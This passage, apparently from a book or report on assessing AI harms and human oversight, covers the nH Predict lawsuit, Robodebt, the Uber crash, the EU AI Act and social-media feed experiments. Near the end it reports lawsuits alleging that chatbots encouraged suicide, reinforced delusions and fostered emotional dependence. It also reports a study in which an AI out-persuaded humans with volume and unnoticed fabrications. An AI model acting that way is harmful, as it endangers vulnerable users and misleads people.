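People also follow a machine's recommendations because their employer wants them to. This is a central issue in a lawsuit that patients' families filed against the American insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care a patient will need after leaving hospital.

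The families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. They also allege that the company expected employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate and disciplined those who did not. UnitedHealth denies that the tool, nH Predict, makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that physicians decide on coverage under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

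In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. The court did not decide whether the allegations about the program were true.

If the 1% target existed, the distinction between advising and deciding mattered very little. An employee with full authority to approve a longer stay, good evidence that the patient needed it, and no automation bias could still have followed the estimate to keep their job. An assessor who asks only whether a person makes the final decision would miss this, and would learn more by asking what happens to an employee who disagrees with the system ten times in a month.

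The complaint's best-known figure should be read as carefully as the 93% from Michigan. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but also that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right and applied to 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win about 180. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be used as an error rate for all denials. The number of wrong denials could be almost anywhere from 180 to nearly 100,000.

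### Advice that persuades

A caseworker can check a recommendation against a file, but a person talking to an AI system may get most of the information they use to judge its advice from the system itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how far such conversations can change opinions and behaviour in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Over four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI systems, human persuaders or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic.

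On political issues, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

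The AI could not have taken any money by itself. It would rank near the bottom for authority on the military standard's scale or on the ten levels of automation, yet it changed where the money went. So a system's lack of authority to act doesn't show that it has little effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the advantage to volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and replied in under a second. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up. A benefits recommender that attached two pages of reasons to every suspension might therefore get more suspensions signed, even if its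 recommendations were no better.

This is limited evidence about ordinary decision aids, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade and participants were giving away only part of an unexpected £1. When the researchers contacted participants again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. That fading would matter a great deal for a standing opinion or a monthly subscription. It matters less for a one-time decision, such as signing a suspension, because the payment has already stopped by the time the effect wears off.

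### The SCHUFA judgment

European courts have had to decide whether a company that only supplies a score can be responsible for the decision based on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only provided information to its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

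The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

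The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score was produced. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain it to her.

The judgment depends on something close to a in the harm formula, though the Court considered how often lenders follow scores in general, whether the scores are right or wrong. The law can therefore treat the same software as advice in one bank and as a decision in another. This also gives a lender that wants to stay outside the rule a reason to let its staff's judgement affect the outcome.

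### The draft EU line between informing and recommending

The AI Act, by contrast, classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, whether or not a person signs off on its output (paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft guidelines). Human involvement still matters a little, because a provider may cite what people do as evidence that the system's own task is minor (paragraph 71).

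Article 6(3) of the Act contains the four exemptions for minor tasks. They share one idea, which is that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The draft's examples show where the line falls:

| Exemption | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting the documents in a visa file into fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
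| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing where completed eligibility checks departed from earlier practice | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving a caseworker the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

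Under paragraph 93, a system that scores or ranks its input will not count as performing a narrow procedural task. A ranking can settle an outcome even though it doesn't tell anyone what to decide. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications for emergency hardship payments and has time to read 200. A system that sorts them by urgency in effect refuses the other 800 without recommending any refusals. Sorting them by date of arrival would have the same practical effect, but it involves no judgement about the applicants.

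Paragraph 108 covers the benefit-suspension system in its new form. Output that informs a caseworker's assessment is preparatory only if it is general, such as a reference to the law. A specific recommendation on a case plays "a decisive role" and can't be preparatory. The Commission therefore assumes a high a for every such system without measuring it. That default seems reasonable given the experiments, but it overstates their findings. Physicians who used CORA kept their correct answer in almost two thirds of the cases in which CORA was wrong.

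The benefit-suspension system would probably fail to qualify for an exemption for another reason too. None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health or economic situation. A program that uses someone's records to determine whether they still qualify for a disability benefit comes very close to profiling them.

The guidelines were still a draft on 12 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, but they will not be binding even then. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading.

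### Does this burden useful tools?

Businesses have objected to the cost of the high-risk rules for some time. Duball reports that more than 110 European companies were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing them. The Commission's draft guidelines may add to their complaints. Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect, and that using one brings its own obligations.

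Some evidence supports the objection. In the CORA experiment, physicians made about 29 errors per 100 questions without help and 17 with it. If a recommender reduced errors in benefit decisions by as much, keeping it out of the office would also harm claimants, and the harm formula doesn't count that harm. A small supplier might respond to the rules by removing the recommendation and selling a search tool instead, even where the recommendation was the useful part.

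The draft replies that high-risk systems remain legal and that the requirements are meant to make them accurate and control their risks (paragraph 68). It adds that the list of high-risk uses is closed, so most systems, even in sensitive areas such as employment or public benefits, face no such duties (paragraph 65). It seems fair to ask the supplier of a system that can stop someone's income to show that the system works before anyone relies on it. The reply is weaker on cost, because a duty can be worthwhile and still drive out a supplier that can't afford it, and the draft doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

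Another complaint is that good review doesn't lower a system's risk category. Suppose the agency trains its caseworkers, cuts their quotas and tests them with planted errors, until they follow only 10% of wrong recommendations. The yearly harm falls from $3.8 million to $400,000, but the system remains high-risk. One reason is that a provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market, when no caseworker has yet accepted or rejected a recommendation. The rate a can also easily rise again, since it depends on staffing and quotas that the agency can change in its next budget without changing the software.

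## Outside oversight: who can stop or reverse an action

A caseworker might save a claimant from a wrong suspension by refusing to sign it, but other people might also step in. A supervisor might notice that suspensions have doubled overnight, a tribunal might restore the payment, or an auditor might discover that the system misreads a class of medical records. In the harm formula, c is the share of wrong actions that all these people together stop or reverse before the harm is done.

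To see what c is worth, take the benefit-suspension system in its original form, acting alone, and add a two-week hold before each payment stops. During the hold a review office checks every case and cancels the suspensions it believes are wrong. If the office catches 80% of the errors, the yearly harm falls from $4 million to 100,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $800,000. If it catches 20%, the harm is still $3.2 million. (In the previous section a refusal to sign lowered a. The total is the same whether an assessor counts a refusal under a or under c, as long as nobody counts it twice.)

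Each office spends ten minutes on each of 100,000 cases, which comes to about 16,700 hours, or ten staff-years. At $80,000 per staff-year, either office costs the agency $800,000. The good office prevents $3.2 million of harm and the poor one prevents $800,000, so the poor one only breaks even. The agency's accounts wouldn't show this, because the agency pays the reviewers while claimants bear the harm.

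Spending ten minutes on every case may also be a bad use of the time. Only one suspension in fifty is wrong, so a reviewer meets an error about once every 500 minutes, or roughly once per working day, and otherwise agrees with the system. Perhaps the agency could pick out 10,000 doubtful cases that contain half the errors. Reviewers could then spend an hour on each, which takes about six staff-years, and if they caught 90% of the errors in those cases, c would be 0.45. That is better than the poor office achieves, and it takes less staff time. But even perfect reviewers could not raise c above 0.5, because the other 1,000 wrong suspensions would never reach them. If the system itself picks the doubtful cases, those 1,000 are probably the errors it makes with the most confidence.

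### What each kind of check can catch

Kandikatla and Radeljić use three common labels for oversight. A *human in the loop* takes part in decisions as the system makes them, a *human on the loop* watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a *human in command* keeps final authority over the system. They recommend a human in the loop for medium and high risks, and consider a human on the loop enough for low ones. The labels describe a person's position, but an assessor also needs to know which errors someone in that position could notice.

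| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A mistake visible in one case file | Facts missing from the file, and patterns across many files |
| Live monitoring | A sudden change, such as ten times the usual number of suspensions | A steady error rate that has existed since the first day |
| Appeal afterwards | A mistake that only the claimant can recognise | Mistakes against people who don't appeal |
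| Audit of the whole system | A wrong rule, an unlawful method, or unequal treatment of a group | Most individual mistakes, and whatever officials hide from the auditor |

Approval works less well for AI agents, because their errors can lie in a sequence of steps. A coding agent may ask its user to approve dozens of actions that each look harmless. For example, it may ask to delete a folder after trying to copy the contents elsewhere three steps earlier. If the copy failed, deleting the folder would lose the files, but a user who sees only the request to delete can't tell whether the copy worked. Asking for approval more often wouldn't solve this, and would leave the user less time for each request.

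An appeal that comes too late does not improve c, but the agency can improve c considerably by continuing payments during the appeal, even if the tribunal works no faster.

An audit hardly affects c directly. If auditors examine a random 1,000 of the 100,000 suspensions, they will find about 20 errors and can get at most those 20 suspensions reversed. But the agency could infer from the sample that its error rate is probably between about 1.1% and 2.9%, which is far more than it could learn from the complaints it happens to receive. It could then fix the cause of the errors and lower p for the following year. Auditors can also count how many of the errors in their sample the review office had already passed.

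Several checks together are often weaker than they look. If reviewers catch half of the errors and appeals catch half of the remainder, the two together catch 75%. But an appeal may add almost nothing if the tribunal relies on the same faulty records as the reviewers.

### Five conditions and Article 14

A checker needs information, time, competence, authority and independence. If it lacks any one of these, its c can be close to zero even if it has the rest. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system must make possible, and it covers some of these conditions much better than others. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

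| Condition | What a reviewer of suspensions needs | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The original records as well as the system's summary | People can monitor the system and interpret its output correctly |
| Time | A long enough hold and a low enough quota to read the file | No explicit rule, though oversight must suit the risk, the autonomy and the context |
| Competence | Knowledge of benefit law and of the system's usual mistakes | People can understand the system's capacities and limits and remain aware of automation bias |
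| Authority | Power to cancel a suspension and to halt the system | People can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system |
| Independence | Pay and promotion that don't depend on the number of suspensions | No explicit rule |

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and some oversight measures may fall to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. A provider can supply a clear screen and an override button, but whether the agency's reviewers get ten minutes per case depends on the agency's budget.

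The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on evaluating AI output, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the clause's legal consequences and describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The division matters because both can contribute to the bias, since the provider controls how confident a recommendation looks and the deployer controls how many a person must review in a given time.

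Article 14 also requires a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system "in a safe state". For a factory machine this usually means that it stops moving, but for the benefit-suspension system it should mean that payments continue. If halting the software also froze payments to everyone whose case was in progress, pressing the button would cause the harm it was meant to prevent, and staff would have a good reason not to press it.

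The article's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each of them misses half of the false matches and they check independently, together they miss a quarter. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone's detention.

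Canada's federal government requires more outside review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, a person must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels. Before using any system above the lowest level, departments must publish at least a summary of an expert review. They must also keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it. The expert review is not fully independent, because a vendor under contract to the department can count as one of the experts.

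### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, began with pilots in 2015 and ended in late 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how it came about, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of its findings.

For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked about 20,000 files in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If the two figures still didn't match, the officer asked the employer for details of the payments.

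Robodebt automated most of this. The department asked recipients to explain the gap online. If they didn't reply, or the system didn't accept their explanation, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

Australian law bases the benefit on what a person earned in each fortnight, and averaging yearly income badly misstates this for people with irregular work. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and properly claim benefits for the other half. Their yearly income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. They would then seem to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights without work.

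A compliance officer who asked the employer for pay dates would have seen the mistake. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from as far back as about five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The designers also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

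In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. Even so, from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Before Robodebt, recipients were protected by an officer who had a duty to find out what someone had really earned and the power to ask the employer. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But staff involvement alone did not prevent the errors, because people who apply a wrong rule by hand make the same mistakes as software, only more slowly. The department had also run a manual version in 2015, in which staff raised debts from the same employer data when people did not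 respond. Later it took on large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and the averaging continued.

Outside checks existed too, and the Commission's overview explains why they had so little effect. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of the debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which might have settled the question for all recipients. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had succeeded.

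The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. It first gave the Ombudsman only newer, more favourable advice. When pressed, it handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report against critics for the next two years.

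The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but considered the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal case. Deception doesn't fully explain the Ombudsman's decision not to question the scheme's legality in its report, because the Royal Commission found the department's explanation unconvincing on its face. An overseer that depends on an agency for information needs some way to test that information.

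Two court cases in 2019 forced the government to get the advice it had avoided, and in November it stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000.

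On top of the refunds, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, after about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 people will share the new sum, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who asked for an individual assessment will probably wait until at least mid-2028.

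The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which address the checks that failed. It recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it. It also recommended that the appeals body publish its important first-level decisions, that agencies open their automated rules to independent experts, and that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions.

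The Commonwealth Ombudsman still received information late in the next case, the automated cancellations of unemployment payments described earlier. The office records that departmental staff briefed it on 27 November 2024 about possibly unlawful cancellations, roughly four months after the last one.

### The Uber test-vehicle crash

On 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to take over if needed, and could have prevented the death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

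The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. Uber had ruled out emergency braking in that situation and relied on the operator to act. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brake without fully replacing them.

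The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her less hard.

This was rather good oversight by the five conditions. The operator could see the road and had a brake and a steering wheel. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She worked for the company running the test, but nothing in the findings suggests that this stopped her from braking. However, she was not paying attention, and the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A reviewer who finds one wrong suspension a day faces a milder form of the same problem.

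It is therefore better for an organisation to take responsibility for keeping its operators attentive than to assume that good employees will be. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate measures against complacency. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure of the system. The operator did fail, but Uber had built a car whose last safeguard was one person's constant attention. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's emergency brake available during automated driving, which helps even when the operator looks away.

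Arizona was not monitoring Uber's self-driving tests closely either. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor, but in one a driver had to take over to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's authorities told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.

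### Ben Green's objection

Some people think such failures are a reason to stop relying on human oversight as a safeguard. In a 2022 paper that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, the researcher Ben Green argued that people cannot do what oversight policies require of them, so the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the faults. Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned human checks work.

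IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is looking at it.

The best reply to Green is that a weak check still helps some people. The review office that catches only 20% of errors saves 400 people a year from losing their payments. That is a good reason to keep the office once the benefit-suspension system is running, but a much weaker reason to launch the system, and Green is mainly concerned with the launch. If the agency won permission only because it promised a review office, the promise also helped cause the 1,600 wrong suspensions a year that the office misses.

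Whether the promise did harm then depends on how many people the agency would have wrongly suspended without the system. If caseworkers alone would wrongly suspend 500 people a year, the system with its weak check makes things worse, but if they would wrongly suspend 3,000, it leaves claimants better off. An agency can't settle this without knowing its own staff's error rate, which many agencies have probably never measured.

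Robodebt supports Green's diagnosis, since ministers used the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. It gives less support to his remedy of moving oversight from individuals to institutions, because the Ombudsman was an institution with legal powers and its own investigators, and it failed too. Institutions still need information and independence to provide effective oversight.

His demand for evidence in advance seems to be the more useful part of his proposal. The agency could try the planted-error test from the previous section on its review office before it stops any payments. If the reviewers caught only 20% of the wrong suspensions, that would be a reason to refuse permission, even if the office had a working stop button and every reviewer had read the manual.

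## Effects on people: severity, reversibility and scale

The benefit-suspension system wrongly stops two people's disability payments of $1,200 each. The first has savings. She phones the agency, a caseworker finds the mistake, and the money arrives two days later. The second has $90 in the bank and can't get through on the phone. She misses two months' rent and her landlord evicts her. In the fifth month the agency admits its error and repays everything it owes. The two cases look much the same in the agency's accounts because both ended with full repayment.

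In the harm formula, the first case raises c and the second adds to s. But an average in dollars does little to explain why the second woman fared so much worse.

### The parts of stakes

*Severity* is how much one person loses. The first woman lost an afternoon and some sleep, and the second lost her home.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can put the person back where they were. An agency can repay money, but it can't give back a flat that someone else now rents. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson and colleagues, 2024) used court records from New York and the Chicago area to study what follows an eviction. Tenants in housing court are often in trouble already, so simply comparing them with other tenants would overstate the effect of eviction. But the courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges ordered more evictions than others, so the researchers could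 isolate the effect of the order. An eviction order increased homelessness and hospital visits over the next two years, and reduced earnings and access to credit. Repaying the tenant months later would undo little of this harm.

*Duration* is separate from reversibility, because a loss that is easy to reverse can still last for years. A clerk could delete a false fraud record in a minute, but the record keeps harming the person until someone does.

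The *number of people* is the easiest part to count. In the example it is 2,000 a year.

The ability to opt out limits how much harm a system can do to the same person. The people a playlist recommender serves worst tend to leave, since a listener who gets nothing but bad songs will stop using it within a week or so. But a disability claimant can't get the benefit from a competing agency, and if the system suspends her payments because it misread her medical records, it may do so again next year.

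*Vulnerability* is how badly a given loss hurts the person who suffers it. It depends on the person's circumstances, which the agency did not create but should expect. The agency pays only people with disabilities, many of whom have no other income, so an estimate of s based on the general population would be far too low.

These parts interact, and the harm often rises sharply at a deadline. If the rent is due on Friday, a payment that arrives on Thursday may do the claimant no harm, while one that arrives the following week may start an eviction. An average correction time of ten days therefore does not show that an agency's errors are harmless.

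### The eight areas of Annex III

The AI Act uses a system's domain in place of most of these measurements. The European Commission's draft guidelines list the eight areas of Annex III. The last column of the table illustrates what might be at stake in each.

| Area | A listed use | What an error could cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Recognising people at a distance | A wrongful arrest |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety functions in the supply of water, gas or electricity | A town's water supply |
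| 3. Education and vocational training | Determining admission | A university place |
| 4. Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | Recruiting staff | A job |
| 5. Essential private and public services and benefits | Evaluating eligibility for public benefits | An income |
| 6. Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Liberty |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Examining asylum applications | Protection from persecution |
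| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges interpret the law | A fair trial |

In most of these areas, an institution has power over someone who can't easily go elsewhere, and a wrong decision can affect that person for years. In infrastructure, the danger comes mainly instead from the number of people who depend on the same supply.

Severity, reversibility and scale reappear in Article 7, which governs additions to the list. The Commission must consider, among other things, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, whether they are vulnerable, and how easily someone could correct the outcome. The legislators in effect already made this judgement for the uses on the original list, so a provider doesn't have to repeat it for every product.

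That avoids a calculation nobody has standardised. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. They think the Act implies that severity should be considered first. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose their measurements so that a system falls into a lower category. Disguising a benefits system would probably be harder than adjusting a score.

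But you can't tell much about a particular task from its domain. Area 4 includes systems that allocate work on the basis of someone's behaviour or personal traits. Read literally, this would cover a program that a café uses to let its most punctual employee choose who waters the plants, even though the worst likely outcome is a dead plant. The program evaluates how people behave at work, so it may well count as profiling, which would rule out the exemptions for minor tasks.

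The opposite mistake is more serious. In one of the draft's examples, a system scores the creditworthiness of a small-business owner whose business is not a separate legal entity. If the system uses only business data, it does not count as evaluating a "natural person" and falls outside the credit-scoring entry. Yet an owner who loses a loan because of a wrong score could lose her only source of income.

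Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, also fall outside the eight areas if they have no listed purpose. The Commission can't add them, because Article 7 lets it add uses only within the existing areas. The Act does ban systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If a companion chatbot isn't covered by the ban, its provider has far lighter duties than the provider of a benefits system, mainly to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

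### When small losses add up

Low stakes per output don't guarantee low total harm. In the example, an unwanted song costs a listener one cent, and a million suggestions cause $600 of harm. To match the $4 million of harm from the benefit-suspension system, the playlist recommender would have to make about 6.7 billion suggestions a year. A service with 20 million listeners would reach that number with 333 suggestions a year to each listener, less than one a day.

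Both groups lose $4 million in total, but the loss per person is very different. Each of the 20 million listeners loses 20 cents, or about ten minutes over a year, while each of the 2,000 claimants loses $2,000. A claimant who loses that much may miss the rent, but a listener won't miss it because of a dull song, however many other listeners are also bored.

Philosophers disagree about whether such losses should be added up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thought he should be rescued at once, whatever the size of the audience, because no single viewer stands to lose anything comparable. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that people regularly let many small benefits outweigh a grave harm to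 a few. A lower speed limit would save lives, but few people think it wrong to keep the higher one for the convenience of many drivers.

I would not expect a risk assessor to resolve this.

 Reporting the largest individual loss beside the total would at least keep the two cases from looking identical.

The timing of errors also matters. If the 2,000 wrongful suspensions are spread evenly over 250 working days, there are eight a day, and an office that can restore ten payments a day keeps up. If one faulty software update causes all 2,000 on the same morning, the last claimant waits 200 working days, or more than nine months. In that case, c falls because the office can't reach most people in time, and s rises because they wait longer.

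Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same screening program and it makes the same error each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer has the same error rate in both cases, but in the second, some good applicants can't get a job at any of the ten.

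A large audience makes rare harms likely, too. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a probability means little until someone specifies the event, much as a "40% chance of rain" can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot has a one in 100 million chance of contributing to a serious injury in any one conversation. Over a billion conversations a year, it would be expected to contribute to ten such injuries, and its provider could truthfully report either figure.

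### Experiments on social-media feeds

A social-media feed resembles the playlist recommender at a very large scale. It orders posts, and users can scroll past any they don't like. Several experiments have tested whether the order changes what people think of their political opponents.

In early 2023, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*) showed about 800 Twitter users posts from two versions of their own feed, one ranked by Twitter to attract engagement and one with the newest posts first. Among political posts, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked, and said those posts made them feel worse about the other side. The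 study does not show whether anyone's attitudes changed for long.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested attitudes more directly in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) used a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed participants either more or fewer of them. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, each by just over two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that such feelings change by a similar amount over about three years in the United States.

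Larger studies of the 2020 US election, which academics ran with Meta, mostly found no effect on attitudes. Guess and colleagues (2023) ran a three-month experiment with more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave a random group of them a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their polarization did not change detectably. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for some of them, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

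These results don't necessarily conflict. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, as Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have been less harmful than usual.

Another explanation is that switching off an algorithm doesn't undo what it has already done. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned US users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, but switching it off had no comparable effect. One reason seems to be that users kept seeing posts from accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. Neither change significantly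 affected how much people disliked the other party.

Together, the experiments show that ranking can change what people see and sometimes what they think. They don't show how long the effects last, and they can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once, because politicians and journalists might then write differently. A two-point shift is trivial for one user, but if a ranking rule pushes millions of people in the same direction, the shifts don't average out as random errors would.

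### Court cases over chatbots and self-harm

The greatest concern with chatbots is severe harm to a small share of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company reported about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. A general-purpose product can therefore reach many vulnerable people, although the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress.

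Bereaved families have sued several chatbot companies. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) reports at least ten known suits by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes the companion service Character.AI. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbots encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions because of deliberate design choices.

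More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* describes a complaint by the family of a 36-year-old who died in October 2025. They allege that Google designed its Gemini chatbot to build emotional dependence and never break character. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced dark ideas about life and death and that OpenAI did not alert them when he asked about suicide.

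Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida, which sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. This accusation may be easier to prove than a family's case, because a state might show that the claims misled consumers without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

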